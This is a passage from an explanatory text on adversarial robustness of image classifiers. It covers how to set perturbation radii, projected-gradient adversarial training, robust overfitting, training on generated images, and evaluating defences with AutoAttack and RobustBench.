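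The formula fits well within the range of the experiments, and it accurately predicted results for two sets of synthetic images not used to fit it. The ceiling is much less certain. All the experiments together used a little over 10^22 operations, so the estimate for human performance extrapolates about a hundred-million-fold. An alternative formula in the same paper has a constant term of 0.52, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. With the quality of synthetic images then available, the ceiling is about 84%. These limits are also for one family of networks and one training method, and a different method could have a different limit.

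To investigate the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images on which the attack succeeded. Their best network had an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 such test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unmodified versions.

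People were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and each person did at least 21% worse than on the unmodified versions. If they had made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images, their average accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of that class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

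The study is good evidence that some balls of radius 8/255 contain images that no longer fit their labels. The figure of 727 is much less reliable. All three people belonged to the research team, and the validity rule did not check whether they could recognise the unmodified image, so some of the 727 may have been hard to read from the start. The study may also have missed invalid images, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool the network, not people, and nobody looked for class-changing images in the 7,371 balls where it failed.

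Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to the ceiling from the scaling law. The match is suggestive at best, because the human figure depends on which images their network got wrong, and the ceiling shifts by several points depending on the formula.

They also conclude that perfect robustness at 8/255 is impossible. Taken literally, this conflicts with the separation result, because a classifier could in principle keep the original label throughout every ball in the dataset at this radius. Such a classifier would have to label a picture of a dog "horse" whenever the original was a horse, just as the certified MNIST network keeps the original label when people see a new digit. The limit applies to models that classify images roughly as people do. If the 727 images are invalid for such a model too, it can score above about 93% only by learning incorrect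 labels.

The network they trained still falls well short of that limit. Of its 2,629 failures, 1,902 were on images that the labellers could recognise, so invalid images explain at most 28% of the failures, and the choice of radius is not a good reason to discount the rest.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) disagree in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, writing that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. They attribute adversarial examples to the huge range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, those images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas photographs of a single class vary in roughly 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied in fewer dimensions tended to be more accurate under attack.

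The disagreement probably comes from differences between the networks under attack. An ordinary network fails after changes that nobody can see, so an attack on it need not alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. But the ball around an image doesn't depend on the network. If it contains a convincing picture of another class, that picture is there even if attacks on ordinary networks never find it.

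### Setting and justifying a radius

The adversary's abilities set a lower limit on ε, and the images and people's judgement set an upper limit. The studies above suggest a way to find both.

1. List the changes that the claim has to cover and measure them in the chosen norm. The largest is the lower limit. Some adversaries only need the picture to stay recognisable, and against them ε should be as large as the next steps allow.
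2. Find the smallest distance between differently labelled images, after correcting duplicates and wrong labels. The radius must be less than half of it. For CIFAR-10 that means below about 27/255.
3. Take a random sample of test images and try to change their class within the candidate radius. Use attacks on robust networks, blends with images of other classes, and editing by hand. Random noise is no substitute, because it rarely changes what a picture shows. Mix the results with unmodified images and have people label them without knowing the original class.
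4. Reduce ε until the share of images that change class is acceptable, and publish that share. If none of 300 random images changes class, the 3/n rule puts the share below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for the methods of alteration that somebody tried.
5. Decide what to do with invalid images before testing any model. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing them from the benchmark, which raised their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Since they had examined only the images on which that network failed, removal could only help it. A fair list would come from a check of all the test images and would apply equally to every model.
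6. Fix ε before training, then report accuracy at several radii from zero to somewhat beyond ε, as Mądry and colleagues did. Readers who would have chosen a different radius can then find the figure they need.

If the lower limit is above the upper one, no radius will work, and the claim needs a perturbation set of a different shape.

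## Adversarial training step by step

For a given norm and radius, training has to find weights that keep the margin positive throughout as many balls as possible. It minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change that number. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 4.6 at p = 0.01.

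Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in its ball:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and E for the average over images x with correct classes y. The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches the ball for the point with the highest loss, which is the same problem an attacker faces. The outer minimisation changes the weights to reduce the loss at those points. Mądry and colleagues trace worst-case objectives of this kind to Abraham Wald's work in statistics from 1939 onwards.

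Nobody can solve either half exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to both.

### One round of training

1. Take a small batch of training images, often 128.
2. Move every colour value in each image by a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. Calculate how the loss responds to each colour value (the gradient) and keep only the signs.
4. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
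5. Bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the edge of the ball, and any value outside 0 to 255 back into that range. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Calculate how the loss at the resulting points responds to the weights, and change the weights slightly to reduce it.

Steps 2 to 6 are projected gradient descent. With Π for the projection, each move is

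x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ).

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven moves per image, on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 100 may therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive every time, the value moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth move would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, and the seventh move leaves it there. From a start at 92, seven moves would reach only 106. In a real image, all 3,072 values change at once, and each move can change the signs of the others' gradients, so many values reverse direction along the way.

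The method uses only the signs of the gradient because moving every value by a full step does the most damage to a linear score, as Goodfellow and colleagues calculated. The random start means that each search begins in a different part of the ball. Mądry and colleagues use one start per image in each pass through the data because the next pass uses a new one.

The main drawback is that training takes about eight times as much computation as usual, because each of the seven moves needs its own gradient calculation before the one that updates the weights.

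### Why one step is not enough

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single move of the full size ε from the original image:

x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear across the ball, and it only doubles the cost of training. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy on the test set at ε = 8/255:

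| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained with FGSM is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so it has not learned to ignore the perturbation. FGSM uses the correct class to compute its perturbations, and they vary so little that the network can learn to recognise them and infer the class. Researchers call this label leaking. The network has not learned to recognise the points that PGD produces, and it misclassifies every test image under that attack. At smaller radii, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar points, and training with FGSM works better than at larger radii.

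Adding a random start also helps, although the improvement can be fragile. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained CIFAR-10 networks with a randomly started FGSM in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). With the recommended step of 10/255, long training runs ended in "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network resists the one-step attack but not a stronger one. A step of 7/255 avoided this. Running PGD on a few training images is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, so it makes sense to do this throughout any single-step training run.

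### What Danskin's theorem justifies

Step 7 treats each adversarial point as fixed while the weights change. But the worst point in the ball depends on the weights, so an update that lowers the loss at the old worst point could raise it somewhere else. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, covers the case where the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one point in the ball has the highest loss. In that case, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that point, with the point held fixed. A small enough step against this gradient therefore lowers the maximum loss too.

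Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Many of their units have a kink where the output switches from zero to positive. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. The larger problem is that PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, though training seems to work anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a point short of the maximum can even give a zero gradient, which stalls training. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an adversary confined to that region.

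When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may fail to give a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, even if the search is perfect and the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproving a claim that Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary of the theorem.

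An update can raise the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose that a network has two weights, u and v, both currently zero, and that the loss is 1 + u + 2v under the first perturbation and 1 + u − 2v under the second. If the search returns the first, the gradient of the loss is (1, 2), and an update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss falls to 0.5 under the first perturbation but rises to 1.3 under the second, so the worst-case loss increases from 1 to 1.3. It would increase with any positive learning rate. Reducing u alone would have lowered both losses.

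Near-ties seem to be common in practice. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, shows in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* that searches from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected update direction. On CIFAR-10, they found that it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales a network's internal values). PGD still did better with the more usual kinked units and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory cannot explain why.

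Training may not converge even if every step goes in a correct direction. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that when the classifier and the adversary take turns making their best response to each other, training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although a robust solution exists. Danskin's theorem therefore motivates adversarial training but does not prove that it works. The evidence that it works is experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

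### How good the search is

Finding the highest loss in a ball should be hard, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks and a search that only climbs can get stuck on a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each image until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

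The searches ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the ball. But for any one image and network, the peaks had very similar losses, with no outliers. The losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

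The experiment is good evidence that restarting PGD gains little on those images. It is weaker evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum, because 100,000 runs of one method can all miss the same higher peak. By the 3/n rule, the starting points that lead to a much higher peak probably make up less than 3 in 100,000 of the ball, but that could still be an enormous number of points. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist, and argue only that they are hard to find with gradients.

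### Why capacity matters

Even a good search doesn't help if the network is too small to fit the adversarial examples it finds. Separating the balls around a set of points may take a much more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network and found that the loss on adversarial training examples fell as the network grew. The smallest networks, as described earlier, predicted a single class for every input.

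On CIFAR-10, a standard network trained with PGD reached a clean accuracy of 79.4%, and one with layers ten times as wide, also trained with PGD, reached 87.3%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, their accuracies were 43.7% and 45.8%. The extra capacity helped much more with clean test images than with attacked ones because there was too little training data.

### Whether a small loss is a guarantee

Mądry and colleagues write that a small adversarial loss gives "a *guarantee* that no allowed attack will fool the network". This is true if the loss is the exact maximum over the ball. Cross-entropy below ln 2, or about 0.69, means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so the network predicts it. If the highest loss in the ball around an image is below 0.69, the network is therefore locally robust at that image.

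In a set of images, each image at which the network is not robust adds at least 0.69 to the sum of the exact maxima. If the average of these maxima is ρ, the network can therefore fail to be robust on at most a fraction ρ/0.69 of the images. An average of 0.0069 would guarantee a robust accuracy of at least 99% on those images. Adversarial training falls short of this guarantee in three ways.

**The search gives only a lower bound on the maximum.** PGD returns the loss at the worst point it has found, and training reduces that loss. The true maximum may fall too, or training may only make bad points harder to find. The network trained with FGSM is an extreme case, with excellent accuracy on the points its own search found and zero accuracy against PGD. PGD is a much better search but has the same limitation. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own network fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when they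 increased the attack from seven steps to 20.

Another weakness, which Cevher points out, is that the point with the highest loss is not always misclassified. Suppose that at one point in the ball the correct class has a probability of 0.30 and nine other classes share the rest equally. The prediction is right, with a loss of 1.20. At another point, the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, so the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest loss would return the first point and miss the error. Cevher describes an alternative, developed with Robey, Latorre and others, in which the search looks for the most negative margin and only the weight update uses cross-entropy.

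**The loss is often far from zero.** Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 54.2% of test images, each of which has a loss of at least 0.69. The average loss over the test set is therefore at least 0.37, more than 50 times the 0.0069 needed for a 99% guarantee. The loss can be much lower on training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a wide network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost completely, even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images.

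A small average loss over the training set guarantees nothing about the balls around other images. In ordinary training this is rarely a serious concern, because large networks that fit their training data perfectly still tend to do well on new data. It is a more serious concern in adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured attacked accuracy on the test set throughout the run. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, attacked accuracy peaked at 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end, even as the network kept improving on attacked training images. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

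| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Attacked accuracy, best | Attacked accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For ImageNet, training continued from a published robust network. On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while accuracy under attack fell, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the drop.

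Robust overfitting differs from the collapse of one-step training. The collapse shows up when a stronger attack is run on the training images, whereas robust overfitting shows up under the same attack used in training, but only on new images.

Rice and colleagues remedied this with a simple form of early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them as training went on, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the chosen version had 53.1% test accuracy under attack, almost the same as the best version from the run (53.3%). Penalizing large weights and altering the images, for example by masking or blending them, did no better than early stopping.

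This changed how much credit later methods deserved. The TRADES paper had reported an attacked accuracy of 56.6%, which looked like a large improvement on PGD training. With the same kind of network and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from PGD training with early stopping. The TRADES result also relied on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, attacked accuracy fell to about 50%. A claim that a new training method is more robust therefore means little unless early stopping was equally available to both methods being compared.

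### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a large gap between training and test images. They consider two classes whose examples follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where the coordinates of μ have a typical size of 1. Even when the noise in each coordinate is as large as a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy. To reach 99% robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius ε, the same approach needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. They also prove that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log d.

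The difference comes from the noise in the learned weights. A classifier learned from one example uses that example, including its noise, as its weights. On a new image, the effects of this noise mostly cancel out, but an adversary can make them add up, as in the earlier linear example. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise until the adversary can no longer exploit it.

For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, but the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not predict how many more photographs CIFAR-10 would need. It also assumes that the data form bell-shaped clouds, which photographs do not. The result does show that a dataset can be large enough for a method to learn to classify well but too small for any method to learn to classify robustly.

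Schmidt and colleagues found that the amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on how the data are distributed. In their second model of the data, every value is either −1 or 1, and linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust. But rounding each value to −1 or 1 before classifying it undoes any small perturbation and removes the need for extra data. Rounding also works on MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that training had turned each of the three into a threshold on the brightness of a single pixel. Rounding doesn't work this way on colour photographs, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will make classifiers of such photographs robust.

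### The cost in clean accuracy

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. The two main explanations are that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict and that the training set is too small for the network to learn both.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict, using an example in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can change every value by 0.06 can shift that average to the value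 expected for the other class, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier in this example. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier has clean accuracy 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

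The proof is sound, but it applies only when classes are much closer together, relative to the perturbation radius, than Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the balance between the two aims explicit. In its usual form, it minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x') ).

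The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, which rewards correctness. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term therefore rewards giving the same probabilities across the ball, whatever the correct class is. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. At zero, this is ordinary training, and a very large β favours a model that gives the same output everywhere. Because the second term doesn't use the label y, the model can also learn from unlabelled images.

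A higher β should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but robustness can stop improving while clean accuracy keeps falling. In their 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried β values from 2 to 6 with a large synthetic training set. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69% and 71.31% and was highest at β = 3. An earlier study found that 5 worked best for a different type of network, so β needs tuning for each design.

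### Training on generated images

If a shortage of data is the main problem, more images should improve both clean and attacked accuracy. Rice and colleagues found early evidence of this when they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs and used an ordinary classifier to label them. With early stopping, attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 53% to 59.8%, and nothing else they tried significantly improved on early stopping alone.

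Since 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 recipes have used synthetic images instead. Researchers train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, then use it to produce millions of new images. These contain no information beyond what the diffusion model learned from the original photographs, but a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has much less opportunity to memorise individual balls.

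Wu and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the share of generated images in training, drawn from a pool of 50 million. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
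| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both columns rise together, which is hard to explain if the network can gain robustness only by losing accuracy. Adding real photographs makes almost no difference once there are many generated ones. The comparison with the first row exaggerates the benefit of generated images, though. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, so the network trained only on real images probably suffered from robust overfitting, and vision transformers are known to do badly on small datasets.

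The rest of the recipe is a larger network and a longer run. Wu and colleagues used TRADES with ten search steps and label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100% to about 64% at their setting of 0.4. A network that hits this target everywhere has a cross-entropy of about 1.4 on the smoothed labels, so the training loss of a modern recipe is not meant to approach zero and can't be compared directly with the 0.69 threshold.

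Their largest network has 302 million parameters. After 2,000 epochs, its clean accuracy was 94.75% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.17%. After 10,000 epochs, these had risen to 95.76% and about 75%. The 95.76% is slightly higher than the clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained network in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 comparison, although the best ordinary networks have also improved since then.

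Wu and colleagues credit the transformer design for their lead over WideResNets, the convolutional networks that had dominated this benchmark. The evidence for this is moderate. After 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images each, a transformer with 85 million parameters scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 70.69% of a WideResNet with 267 million, more than three times as many. Extending training to 10,000 epochs added 2.8 points to the largest transformer, more than the change of design did. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet, also trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 73.71% with better synthetic images, but neither group trained both designs on those images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, note in their review of earlier work that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of scale.

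These gains take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of 128 of Google's AI chips, where the largest network processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual in this field, 10,000 epochs took about 43 hours, or about 5,500 chip-hours, to train a network that sorts 32 by 32 pixel images into ten classes. Rice and colleagues had trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks on a single consumer graphics card.

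## Testing the trained model with attacks

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its search finds, so testers attack the trained network again on new images, using longer or different kinds of search.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Anyone can confirm a success by measuring the altered image's distance from the original and running the network on it once. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

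### Longer searches find more

Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with increasingly thorough searches at ε = 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%.

| Attack | Gradient calculations per image | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

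The network is the same in every row. On at least 390 of the 10,000 test images, the 40-step search with one start missed an adversarial example that the longest search found. This is compatible with the experiment in which 100,000 starts led to peaks of very similar loss. That experiment covered only a handful of images, and a slightly higher peak can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one where the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero.

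Even 2,000 gradient calculations did not find every failure. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested a version of this network in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. (Its clean accuracy was 98.53%, so the weights may not be identical.) Their best gradient-based attack left an accuracy of 90.57%, while a random search that used no gradients reduced it to 88.56%. The gradient-based attacks probably did worse because the network's first layer applies thresholds to the brightness of each pixel. A threshold function is flat over much of its range, so its gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the pixel.

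### Gradient masking

A classifier with a single input value is enough to show how this happens. Suppose its margin at x is

m(x) = 1 − 4 × max(0, |x| − 0.2),

and we test it around x = 0 with ε = 0.5. The margin is 1 everywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Outside that range it falls steadily, reaching zero at |x| = 0.45 and −0.2 at the ends of the ball. Every point with |x| above 0.45 fails, and these points make up a tenth of the ball.

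PGD never finds the failures if it starts at the centre. The gradient there is zero, so x never moves, and the lowest margin found after a thousand steps is still 1. A uniform random start has a 60% chance of landing outside the flat part, where PGD follows the gradient to a failure. The chance that ten random starts all land inside the flat part is about 1 in 10,000. But if the flat part extends to 0.49 and the margin then falls to −1 at 0.5, a random start lands outside the flat part only 2% of the time, and a tester needs about 150 starts for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

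This is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. It makes a gradient-based search fail without making the classifier more robust. Testing x = 0.5 directly would reveal the error.

Large scores alone can also cause masking. Suppose the network that gave "cat" a score of 4.1 and "dog" 2.6 has all its scores multiplied by 100. Its predictions don't change, so it is exactly as robust as before. But the margin is now 150, which makes the probability of "dog" about 10^−65. At the precision neural networks normally use, this rounds to zero and the probability of "cat" rounds to one, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

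### Defences that relied on masking

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR had just accepted. All came with claims of robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's design and weights, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradients that the design itself had made useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, using a different technique for each cause:

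- Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or compression. The attack runs the real processing, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth approximation had taken its place. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. When the processing barely changes the image, "no change at all" is often a good enough approximation.
- Others add randomness, so that a gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many runs.
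- A few put the image through a long loop of calculations before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back. The attack rewrites the input in terms of other variables that avoid the loop, or uses BPDA to bypass it.

Thermometer encoding illustrates the first problem. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, and 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce these accuracies to 0% and 30%. The 30% is below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network without the encoding. The designers of thermometer encoding had trained their network against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

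Another defence resized and padded each ImageNet photograph at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that searching over more of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

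The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and one was Mądry and colleagues' own.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
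- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

The one-dimensional example shows all of these signs except the first when PGD starts at the centre. The original results for thermometer encoding also showed the second sign: adversarial examples made for a different network cut the model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that add noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar point when they proposed the list. The absence of all five signs is therefore only weak evidence for a result, though the presence of any one is a good reason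 to distrust it.

### What AutoAttack combines

By 2020, papers were reporting attacked accuracies from many different attacks, often with poorly chosen settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. **PGD with an automatic step size.** Ordinary PGD depends heavily on its fixed step. This version starts with steps of 2ε. At set points it checks its progress, and if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. It uses cross-entropy.
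2. **The same search with a loss that ignores scale.** The basic form of this loss is minus the margin, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 4.1, 2.6 and 1.1, it is −1.5/3.0 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if every score is 100 times as large. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them.
3. **FAB, a search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.** It uses gradients, but pursues a different goal from PGD and still works on some networks with masked gradients.
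4. **Square Attack, a random search.** It sees only the network's scores and never uses a gradient, so zero or misleading gradients can't stop it. It may query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran all four separately on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. The results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at a radius of 8/255 or 0.031, show why one attack is not enough:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
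|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues' | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

Using only the first attack would have given Pang and colleagues' network a robust accuracy of 89.48%, but another attack succeeds on every image. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack found thousands. In the second row, robust accuracy is almost two points lower under the combined attacks than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

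AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from running PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each.

It is harder to know how far AutoAttack's figures exceed the true robust accuracy. The best evidence comes from networks that also have a certified accuracy. For the small CIFAR-10 network discussed at the start, the gap between the two figures was 0.4 points. For an MNIST network by the same researchers, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy from 96.38% to 93.96%, and the certified accuracy was 93.32%, so AutoAttack missed failures on at most 64 of 10,000 images. These small gaps are encouraging, but both networks were trained in a way designed to make proofs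 easy, which may also make their failures easier for attacks to find, so the gap could be much larger for other networks.

### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack and accept only the kinds of network on which it tends to be reliable. A network must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output every time for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Designs that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may exclude a good defence, because they know of no standard test that works on designs that break them.

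Entrants must also publish a paper and share the network's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column and ranks the network by it.

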